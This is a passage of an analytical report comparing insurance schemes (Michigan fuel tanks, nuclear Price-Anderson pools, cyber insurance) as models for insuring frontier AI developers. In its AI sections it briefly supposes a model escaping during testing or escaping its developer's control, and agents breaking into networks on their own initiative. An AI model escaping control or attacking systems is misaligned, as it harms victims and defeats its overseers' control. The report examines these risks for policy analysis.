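| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were becoming stricter. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

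That calculation assumes that without the switch Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as the rate in Illinois. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more to gain from the federal standards. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as the rate in Illinois, the switch would still have prevented about 2,000 leaks, worth roughly $250 million.

Michigan's switch to private insurance did not cause more stations to close. The share of facilities in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan between 1990 and 2003, and by 57 points in Illinois. Private insurance cost stations an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year, which was small compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 needed to acquire and develop a site. But the stations that closed in Michigan had worse leak records than those that closed in Illinois, and this accounts for about half of Michigan's extra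 improvement. The other half came from stations that stayed open and became safer. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these stations did not rise after the switch, while it rose by 31% at comparable stations in Illinois.

Michigan's owners may have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues have no direct data on this but think it unlikely, because an owner who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors would probably find the leak when the tank was removed. A more serious weakness is that only one state in the study changed its system. The published margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for the chance that something else happened in Michigan at about the same time. Nine other states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues call for similar studies there.

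### How far the results apply to AI

Insurers in Michigan could price the risk of tank leaks easily. Most leaks come from old tanks, and an insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form. Leaks were also common enough to test the prices against, since an insurer covering 1,000 Michigan facilities in the early 1990s would have seen about 65 a year. By contrast, if ten AI developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, their insurer would expect one claim per decade. If all ten adopted a measure that halved the risk, it would expect one every two decades. Claims would be too rare for the insurer to learn from them, in any useful time, whether the measure worked.

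The Michigan result therefore applies best to frequent, fairly small AI losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements. It supports risk-based premiums for catastrophes only if insurers can judge precautions without relying on past claims. Makers of the best fuel tanks offered a 30-year warranty against corrosion, but no supplier can promise anything similar about a frontier model.

Sureties in Texas needed less technical knowledge. They could look at an operator's finances and its record with the regulator, and the state could see whether a well had been plugged. Sureties could check AI developers' finances too. But abandoning a well is a deliberate choice with a known cost, while most of the AI harm that worries legislators would be accidental and of unknown size. The fall in orphan wells is therefore weak evidence that a bond would prevent AI accidents.

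The required amount also matters. The Texas bond changed the conduct of firms for which it was a large sum but had little effect on the biggest. Anthropic's yearly revenue is more than three times what Trout thinks private insurers might cover for one company, so a requirement those insurers could meet would burden Anthropic much less than the $25,000 bond burdened the smallest drillers.

Texas also gives the state's claim for environmental costs priority over secured lenders. Otherwise an operator could pledge all its assets to a lender and leave nothing for the clean-up. People injured by an AI system would usually have no such priority, so a developer could keep its assets out of their reach by pledging them to lenders.

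The benefit from small firms leaving the industry is the hardest result to apply to AI. Larger oil companies had better records on the harms the rule was meant to reduce. Nobody has comparable evidence that large AI developers are safer than small ones, and the largest train the most capable models. If an insurance requirement moved work from small developers to large ones, the total risk could rise or fall.

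Another danger is that lawmakers may require cover before private insurers are ready to supply it. Congress did this with fuel tanks, and many states filled the gap with subsidised funds that charged careful and careless owners the same fee. Legislators would face similar pressure to subsidise cover if they required AI developers to carry billions of dollars of it today, since OpenAI reportedly found no more than $300 million for new AI risks.

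## Nuclear power: insurance pools under the Price-Anderson Act

Fuel tanks leaked often enough for insurers to learn from past claims, but American insurers had no such record for nuclear reactors in the mid-1950s, when power companies were deciding whether to build them. Hardly any commercial reactors existed, and a bad accident could cost more than any insurer could pay. The power companies largely refused to build without insurance.

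In 1956 insurers formed a pool, in which many companies each took a share of every policy. It offered $60 million of liability cover when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). This report to Congress was written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which now runs the pool, supplied much of the report's material on insurance, so its favourable view of the arrangement is partly the insurers' own.

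Even $60 million of private insurance was far too little for a catastrophe, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided for up to $500 million of federal money above the private policy and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with payments from the power companies. By November 1982 private insurance and these payments together exceeded $560 million, and the federal backstop for large reactors ended.

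### What is available for one accident

Each reactor site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, including a closed one in California, pay a retrospective premium, which is due only after a member has caused a loss. The premium is at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money still falls short.

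| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy for the site | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

This total is also the cap on liability, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts at about $16.3 billion. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed to consider further relief but has not promised any particular sum.

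Private insurers supply only 3% of the $16.3 billion in coverage, and their contribution has not grown in real terms. The $60 million they originally offered was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million the pool offered in 2019. Nearly all the growth in coverage has come from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents.

Those promises would take years to collect. Under the 2020 rules, owners could be charged at most about $20.5 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full retrospective premium of $137.6 million would have taken almost seven years. If owners defaulted after an accident, ANI would advance up to $30 million, less than a fifth of the full premium now owed for one reactor. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined how the insurance rules applied to the limited liability companies that own some reactors.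 A company with few assets besides a reactor could struggle to pay, especially if that reactor had just had the accident.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The American scheme would cover about 8% of that sum. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $200 billion includes costs such as replacement electricity and lost reputation, which American victims might be unable to claim.

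Estimates for American plants are lower. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the owners' estimates of the costliest accident at five plants, and three exceeded the $16.3 billion cap. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion at a rural reactor in New York State to $56.8 billion at the Fermi plant in Michigan, where the scheme would cover 29% of the damage.

### Channelling and the waiver of defences

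Channelling directs liability for an accident to the reactor's operator. The Price-Anderson scheme does this through the operator's insurance, which also covers everyone else who may have contributed to the accident, such as the reactor's designer or the maker of a faulty valve, except the federal government. Victims can collect from one source without first proving who was at fault, and suppliers do not each need a large nuclear policy. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

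Channelling liability to the operator also benefits insurers. Without it, the designer, the valve maker and the operator would each want cover, and an insurer that had sold each of them $100 million could owe $300 million for a single accident. Insurers told Arceneaux and colleagues that they would protect themselves by offering less cover, which would leave less for the operator's policy. But under channelling, a supplier whose valve causes a disaster owes the victims nothing from its own funds, so liability gives it little reason to make safer valves unless operators insist on them.

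In an ordinary lawsuit, a defendant may argue that it took proper care, that the victim was partly to blame or that the claim came too late. The operator and its insurer give up these defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal term for an accident with severe consequences outside the site. Victims must still sue within three years of learning of their injury and its cause. The waiver creates strict liability, but victims must still show that radiation from the plant caused the harm, which can be difficult when a cancer appears decades later. Courts have generally rejected claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

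### Setting a price without past accidents

The first insurers had no accidents to count, so they relied on judgment, and American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) still does. It compares reactors by type, size, location, operating record and containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material if the reactor fails. Size and location usually affect the price most, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in a rural area.

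The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. An insurer with no other costs would charge this premium if it expected to pay out the whole limit about once in 450 years.

The pool also refunds part of its premiums when the industry's claims are low. It puts roughly 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims and returns any refund ten years later. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve payments from 2008. At that rate, the refund on a $1.1 million premium would be about $760,000, more than two-thirds of the original price, although insurers keep the interest. The pool can therefore charge a cautious price for an unfamiliar risk and return much of it if claims turn out to be low. But because refunds depend on the whole industry's claims, a careful operator gets back the same share as a careless one.

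Trout thinks the insurers priced the risk well. He cites a 1981 study that calculated from their premiums an implied rate of about one serious accident per 400 years of operation of a single reactor. The government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992, an NRC study based on actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

This is encouraging evidence, but it does not show that insurers knew the true rate. Premiums cover more than expected claims, so the rate they imply is higher than the rate insurers expect. High premiums may also reflect caution, which happened to be right in this case.

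### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The pool's only large test came in March 1979, when equipment faults, design problems and workers' errors led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC found no detectable effects on anyone's health. The governor advised nearby pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned the unspent money, and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

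Lawsuits continued until 2003, and the pool paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million in expenses. The first layer held $140 million, so the owners of other reactors paid no retrospective premiums. The accident showed that the pool could pay moderate claims quickly, but it did not test the much larger second layer.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Price-Anderson insurance covers harm to outsiders, so it could not pay for the cleanup. An operator evidently has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown even if it never expects to pay a victim, because a meltdown can destroy its plant.

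### How ANI, NEIL and INPO check safety

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to afford a clean-up. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, which only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides. NEIL is a mutual owned by the power companies, which share one another's losses and so have a financial interest in one another's safety.

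NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). INPO inspects plants, rates them and shares the methods of the best ones. A poor rating can raise what a plant pays NEIL. INPO can also pressure managers directly. After one power company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

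American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends its own engineers to the sites it insures and gives operators the engineers' reports and recommendations. The findings are used in a rating that can add a surcharge to the liability premium. In judging a reactor's record, ANI considers releases of radioactive material, abnormal events and compliance with Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules.

Insurers' engineers also examine plans for new reactors. In its introduction to an interview with ANI's director of specialty risk engineering, the broker WTW (2026) said this work "quietly determines whether projects move forward". WTW sells services to nuclear developers and has an interest in stressing the importance of insurance, but a developer cannot operate a reactor without the required policy.

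### The dispute over the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy because no operator pays for the risk of harm above $16.3 billion. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market think tank AIER, calls for market conditions to determine both insurance and safety, without government incentives. Arceneaux and colleagues recommend keeping the Act but acknowledge that an operator has less financial reason to prevent a very large release if its liability would be the same as for a large one.

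For the operator that causes an accident, liability becomes a weak incentive long before damages reach the cap. If a company with one reactor does $16.3 billion of harm, insurers pay the first $500 million. The company then pays a retrospective premium of about $166 million, or 1% of the harm, and the owner of every other reactor pays the same amount per reactor. Above $500 million, each additional $1 billion of damage costs the company only about $10.5 million. Sharing the damage this way gives the industry a reason to monitor the least safe operator, but does little to make that operator pay for its own carelessness.

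The value of the cap depends on the chance of an accident that exceeds it. At Fermi, the worst case of $56.8 billion is $40.5 billion above the cap, and the owner's estimate implies that it would happen about once in 140,000 years. The expected harm above the cap is about $290,000 a year. If the plant had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident, that figure would be about $18 million a year, more than 60 times as much. With so few severe accidents to study, economists can defend very different figures. In the doctoral dissertation *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst tries to correct earlier work on the size and even the definition of the subsidy.

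Economists also have to decide what would happen without the cap. Trout argued in 2024 that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so compulsory insurance with a cap set well above the company's assets is an improvement. A company worth $2 billion could pay victims at most $2 billion on its own, while the Price-Anderson scheme would provide up to $16.3 billion. The cap gives such a company little protection, but it protects a much richer owner more because a court could otherwise take more of that owner's assets.

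Japan's experience after Fukushima supports part of this argument, because the public helped finance the compensation even though the plant owner's liability was unlimited. The owner, TEPCO, accepted that there would be no upper limit on what it owed, but it needed state support to pay, and the government provided bonds worth about $60 billion. Other Japanese power companies with nuclear plants also contributed, much as American owners would through retrospective premiums.

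Defenders of the Act say that without it there would be neither an American nuclear industry nor a pool to compensate victims of its accidents. Congress recognised in 1957 that the threat of enormous liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive and "thwart the development of nuclear energy", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. The power companies' reluctance to build supports this claim. But if an activity cannot afford to insure its full risk, its benefits may be smaller than its costs, like those of the $40 million project in the example of the firm with $2 billion. Even if the industry needed the cap, that need justifies the cap only if nuclear power was worth having at its full cost.

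Senator McClure defended the Act in 1985 by pointing out that the government had never paid anything in liability claims. That is a fair reply to the claim that the scheme has already cost taxpayers a fortune, but it is little evidence of the subsidy's size, since protection against a rare disaster can be valuable for decades before anyone has to pay for it.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years, mainly because companies were about to introduce new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). A shorter extension would have made Congress review the scheme sooner, once it knew more about these designs.

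### How much credit insurers deserve for safety

American reactors have not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, or the liability claims that would follow one. It is hard to say how much insurers contributed to this record. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes a partnership in which the federal government, insurers and power companies all had reasons to prevent accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, writes the safety rules and can order a reactor to shut down.

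Michigan's switch to private insurance allowed economists to compare its underground fuel tanks with those in neighbouring states. Nobody can make a similar comparison for American reactors, because they all have the same regulator and buy liability cover from the same pool. Safety rules and industry inspections both became stricter after Three Mile Island, so their effects are hard to separate.

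Trout reports that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and INPO's safety index. This is the best evidence that ANI's inspectors can recognise a dangerous plant. But ANI considers a reactor's regulatory record when it sets premiums, so some of the correlation may come from ANI using the NRC's findings. The correlation also does not show that operators became safer because of what ANI told or charged them.

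Liability premiums are probably too small to have a large effect. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $30 per megawatt-hour earns about $237 million a year in revenue. A $1.1 million premium is less than 0.5% of that, and a surcharge that doubled it would cost less than two days' revenue. If the NRC orders the reactor to close for a month, the operator loses about $20 million in sales.

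Insurers probably helped most by giving the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) authority over operators and by providing a second set of inspectors. But when INPO's warnings led to the dismissal of two executives, the pressure came through the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO might have had much less influence if the NRC had been unable to act on INPO's findings.

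### How frontier AI differs

Trout has proposed a version of this scheme for frontier developers, but AI lacks several features that made reactors insurable, most obviously a fixed site. ANI can count the people and value the property around a reactor before it sets a premium, and after an accident it can open a claims office nearby. The Act also sends lawsuits to the federal court for the district where the accident happened. A model used over the internet could harm people in many countries on the same day, and an insurer would have no defined area to assess when estimating the damage.

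Nuclear policies also define the harm they cover in clear physical terms. It must come from the hazardous properties of nuclear material that is at the insured site, has escaped from it, or is in transit. Other insurers can therefore exclude the same harm with little doubt about the boundary. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model, however, may look much like any other cyberattack. The blogger aashishreddy argues that causation is also harder to trace for AI, because a failed reactor leaves a clear trail from the accident to the harm, while an AI model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. Waiving the developer's defences would not help victims who could not show that its model was involved.

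Operators can shut down a reactor, and its fuel is hard to move unnoticed, but a thief can copy a model's weights and keep running the copy after the developer has switched off the original. The insurer might inspect the developer's data centre thoroughly and still know nothing about the computers running the stolen copy.

An AI developer may also lose less of its own property in an accident than a reactor's owner would. A meltdown destroys the reactor, but if someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer's chips and buildings remain intact. Customers might leave and regulators might intervene, but the developer would not automatically face a cost like the $973 million clean-up at Three Mile Island. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the developer's incentive to take care.

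The nuclear scheme also spreads the cost of an accident over many reactors. To match the $15 billion that the owners of the 95 reactors would pay in retrospective premiums, five frontier developers would have to promise $3 billion each. They would also have to stay solvent for years after the accident, and they are much younger than most power companies.

Most of what ANI considers when pricing a reactor changes slowly. American power reactors fall into two main types, boiling-water and pressurised-water, and a plant's size and location stay the same for decades. ANI can therefore compare one reactor with many similar ones and reuse much of what it learned at the last inspection. Frontier AI developers do not build to a few standard designs that outsiders can examine, and they may replace a leading model within months. A developer can also change an existing model's risk overnight by letting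 it run code or control other software. An insurer might therefore have to redo its inspection from scratch partway through a one-year policy.

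## Cyber insurance: premiums for a risk that keeps changing

Cyber insurers have spent two decades covering losses from attacks on computer systems, such as stolen data, ransom demands and the lawsuits that follow. Those systems and the attackers' methods change almost as fast as AI models do. The insurers' record is therefore a useful test of whether premiums can keep up with a fast-changing technical risk, and whether policyholders become safer.

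### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for regulation by insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which they condensed for the Cato Institute. They argue that insurers often have better information than government agencies and stronger reasons to use it. An agency may inspect only a small sample of firms, and its staff earn no more when accidents fall, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Some pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to examine their construction and teach operators safer methods.

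A discount also lets each firm decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, whereas a regulator usually has to require it of everyone or no one. An insurer may value precautions that individuals neglect, such as Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have one, it deters them from stealing any car, and the owner who buys it gets only part of the benefit. A company that insures many cars gets more of it, and American insurers often cut the premium by 20% for owners who installed one. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff add that insurers influence safety through the way they handle claims and by working with public regulators.

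Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of insurers' efforts to reduce risk, such as inspections and discounts, may only offset the moral hazard that insurance creates, leaving the policyholder no safer than if it were uninsured. Competition makes the problem worse by discouraging insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer spends $1 million learning how to prevent a type of loss, a rival can copy the method and offer the same customers a lower price.

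Abraham and Schwarcz even argue that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance, so it deserves no credit as a safety tool. Trout thinks this is misleading, because a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. But the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail badly.

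### Questionnaires and the ransomware losses

The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. Customers could then sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to enlarge the market. Officials hoped that insurers would spread good computer security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*).

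Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. The questionnaires asked, for example, whether an applicant encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could honestly answer "yes" but have forgotten to turn on the second check for some old accounts, and an attacker needs only one such account. Because insurers could not measure security well, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

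Small premiums help explain why insurers did not investigate further. Trout puts a typical cyber premium at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $10 million policy brings in $5,000 to $50,000 a year. A thorough test of a large company's network could cost much of that, and the customer might prefer a rival insurer that required only a completed form.

Insurers knew too little about ransomware to foresee the jump in claims in 2019 and 2020. In these attacks, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling premiums for many policyholders, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The broker Marsh found that its American clients paid 130% more on average in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, when increases were steepest, about two years after claims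 began to climb.

Some delay is unavoidable, because an insurer normally fixes the price of a policy for a year and then needs time to see what the claims cost. Insurers track the result with the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. A simplified example shows what happens when attacks suddenly double:

| Stage | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio |
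|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks increase | $100 million | $40 million | 40% |
| Attacks double, old prices still apply | $100 million | $80 million | 80% |
| Prices double, attacks stay at the new level | $200 million | $80 million | 40% |

By the third stage the insurer has solved its own problem, but its customers still suffer twice as many attacks as at the start. Careful and careless customers have had the same price rise, so neither group has learned anything about the value of its precautions.

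Prices were falling slightly by late 2023, according to Marsh's index, and Trout reports that loss ratios have returned to pre-pandemic levels. He blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely on COVID-19, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers and gave criminals new ways to frighten people. On this view, cyber insurers understood cyber risk reasonably well but failed to foresee a pandemic. The pandemic probably did make matters worse, but it can't explain the part of the increase that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019. The recovery in loss ratios also doesn't settle whether insurers understood the risk, since higher premiums alone could have produced it.

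### Whether security requirements reduced claims

After the ransomware losses, insurers stopped relying on questionnaires alone. Many now refuse to cover a company without multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers also scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, sometimes with help from the cloud companies that host those systems. A scan can reveal an unprotected server three months into a policy, while a yearly questionnaire would miss it until renewal.

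These changes address part of the complaint about questionnaires, but it is harder to show that they prevented attacks. Insurers raised prices and tightened their conditions at about the same time, and either change would lower the loss ratio. In the example, an insurer could also have returned to 40% by keeping prices the same and requiring controls that halved the claims, so the industry's loss ratio doesn't show which change lowered it.

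In 2023, Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off services they did not need, were much less likely to have suffered a successful attack. Multi-factor authentication helped far less unless a company used it for every remote login and administrator account. These findings support the insurers' choice of controls and the complaint that a "yes" on a form gives insurers too little information. But companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too, so the comparison overstates how much any one control would help a reluctant customer whose insurer required it.

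Better evidence that monitoring works comes from car insurance. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which American drivers could let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer. The study separates the effect of monitoring from the choice to accept it, which comparisons of cyber insurance customers can rarely do.

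Unlike drivers, companies that buy cyber insurance face opponents who study their habits. If one company improves its defences, criminals may attack another instead, so an insurer could see its own claims fall while the total number of attacks stays the same. Insurers can also add to the danger by paying ransoms. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that these payments finance more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increase demand for insurance.

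### How lawyers hide the causes of breaches

To learn which precautions work, an insurer needs to know how attackers got into the companies that made claims. Insurers often don't have this information, although the investigators who examine a breach usually do. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others to find out why.

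In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep many communications with its lawyer secret, and it can extend to experts the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After an attack, companies therefore often have an outside lawyer hire the investigators and run the whole response, so that they can try to keep the findings out of court if customers sue.

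The lawyers protect the findings by limiting who sees them and what anyone writes down. Some tell investigators not to recommend improvements, since recommendations could read like a list of failings. One investigator had learned never to comment on a client's security, even if its password was as weak as "passw0rd". Increasingly, lawyers tell investigators not to write a final report.

Insurers almost never receive written findings. The lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone, a process one insurer compared to a game of telephone. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers photograph them. Lawyers fear sharing a document would end its legal protection, and some also fear the insurer would use it to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

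Insurers could insist on seeing the forensic reports, but many policies also cover lawsuits after a breach, so the insurer shares the policyholder's interest in secrecy. Insurers also worried about losing customers to less demanding rivals, and some admitted that they would not know how to use a forensic report. One underwriter had rebuilt a ransomware pricing model after the losses of 2020, but had done so "from my understanding and not from real data".

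This is a serious problem for the theory of regulation by insurance, because it undermines the information advantage that Ben-Shahar and Logue claim for insurers. An insurer that pays thousands of claims will learn what breaches cost, but it may learn little about which missing controls allowed them. By the time of the interviews, around the end of 2021 and early 2022, a few insurers had already begun to demand reports before paying, and one had drafted a policy that required customers to hand them over. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different legal rule, which would keep the response to an incident confidential but require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence.

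### What the cyber record implies for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff applied these lessons to AI in an August 2025 paper. They argue that if legislators increase developers' liability, developers will buy insurance, and insurers will decide which safety measures earn a lower premium. But insurers that cannot tell a safe developer from an unsafe one will charge by size and sector, as they do for cyber risk, and developers will conclude that spending on safety does not save them money.

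Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than computer networks. Companies rarely have to report AI failures, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. A victim and its insurer may never learn that a criminal used a model to plan a break-in. The exceptions are visible and frequent harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff want government to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

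Trout replies that the cyber record does not settle the matter, because results depend on the type of risk, policyholder, insurer and market. Cyber insurers sell many fairly small policies in a competitive market, so they can start with low limits and correct their prices as claims come in. A frontier developer would need a few very large policies, and an insurer that could lose billions on one accident has to study the risk before any claims arrive. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. At an annual premium of 0.5% of the limit, a $100 million policy brings in $500,000 a year, ten times the largest premium in the $10 million example.

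Trout also points out that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by red-teaming it, or deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. Companies can similarly pay friendly hackers to attack their networks, yet cyber insurers relied on questionnaires for years. Cheap tests therefore help only if insurers have a reason to use them. Trout argues that large policies give them one, but the evidence for this comes mostly from specialised insurers such as the nuclear pool.

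Trout also replies that even crude premiums do some good. A premium based on size doesn't reward a developer for being careful, but it rises as the business grows, so the developer at least pays more when it creates more risk. It can also discourage work that is not worth its risk, like the $40 million project in the earlier example. Trout notes that cyber insurance has stayed profitable with premiums like these, but concedes that profits show little about whether insurers price individual companies correctly.

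However, revenue may be a poor guide to a frontier developer's risk. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion to about $68 billion in little more than a year, so a premium proportional to revenue would have risen about 34-fold, whether or not the risk had grown. The premium would also not have changed when the company began testing a dangerous unreleased model, although Trout's example of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing. An insurer would have to measure something more closely tied to the danger, such as what the model can do and which computers it can reach.

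Both sides want more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, two decades after California's law on data theft. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes protect policyholders from lawsuits at the expense of safety, and he says disclosure rules make this harder. He would also use strict liability. Under negligence, a company has a reason to bury a report that it ignored warnings, because the report can lose it the case. A strictly liable company has to pay anyway, so it gains more from using the report to prevent the next accident than from hiding it.

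### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Cyber insurers also found that a policy can fail over who carried out an attack. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware but destroyed data with no practical way to recover it, and it spread far beyond Ukraine. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed Russia's military. Trout puts the worldwide cost at about $10 billion, of which insurers covered about $3 billion.

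The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It held that a policyholder would understand the exclusion to mean armed conflict, and that insurers had not changed the wording even though they knew states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its property insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

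The Merck case weakens one of Trout's arguments. Cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya, and he infers that they had priced large attacks correctly. But Merck's claim, nearly half of the $3 billion, fell on property insurers, who had not meant to cover such an attack. Cyber insurers' loss ratio was low partly because silent cover in other policies absorbed much of the loss.

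Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which many insurers sell cover, responded with new rules in August 2022. From the end of March 2023, insurers there had to exclude, at a minimum, war and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a state's ability to function or its security from new and renewed standalone cyber policies. A policy can therefore still cover the theft of one company's data by government hackers. It must also specify whether it covers computers outside the affected state, where much of NotPetya's damage occurred.

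Attributing a cyberattack to a state remains difficult. Governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and a company whose factories have stopped can't wait that long to be paid. Lloyd's required policies to set out how the insurer and policyholder would decide which state was responsible. Model clauses written for the market let an insurer rely on a reasonable inference if no government has yet named the attacker. This lets the insurer reach a decision sooner, but the two sides could then argue in court over whether the inference was reasonable.

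### Attacks by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If an agent breaks into a company's network on its own initiative, there may be no state behind the attack, and the Lloyd's exclusion would then not apply. Cyber policies commonly pay for unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether a person or a program gained it. Such a policy could therefore cover the attack without mentioning agents, at a premium that took no account of them. A policy sold in January would also cover attacks by an agent released in November, with no change in premium.

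A cyber policy may not cover losses caused by the policyholder's own AI agent. Schwarcz and Wolff mention agents that order unwanted supplies or send money to the wrong place. Because the company gave the agent permission to make payments, there may be no intruder and no unauthorised access for the policy to cover.

In January 2026 Trout reported that some insurers had begun excluding AI risks, while specialists competed to cover them expressly. He thought insurers still had silent, unpriced exposure to the worst cases, including an AI system that escapes its developer's control and damages computers elsewhere. Many cyber policies would reduce the insurer's share of such a loss, because they exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or have low limits.

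A cyber insurer that pays a victim can often sue whoever caused the loss to recover the money. If an AI developer's agent attacked many victims, their cyber claims could therefore become one large claim against the developer and its liability insurer. The cyber insurer would first have to prove which model was involved and, if the law requires fault, what the developer did wrong. For that it would need detailed forensic records from its policyholders, whose lawyers have often told investigators not to write them.

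## Self-driving cars and frontier models: where the law requires cover

Some places require somebody to show in advance that they can pay for harm caused by a self-driving car. People hit by one there can therefore recover their losses more easily than victims of an AI agent's cyberattack. The main American and European laws on frontier models have no similar requirement, although the European Parliament once proposed compulsory insurance for other kinds of high-risk AI.

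### California's $5 million requirement

A California law of 2012 requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests self-driving cars on public roads or offers them to the public. The company can use insurance, a surety bond or proof that it has enough money of its own, so this is the mixed rule that Shavell compared with a pure asset minimum.

An ordinary California driver needs cover of $60,000 for injuries and $15,000 for property damage in one accident. The manufacturer's requirement is 67 times that total, but it applies to the company as a whole, however many cars it runs.

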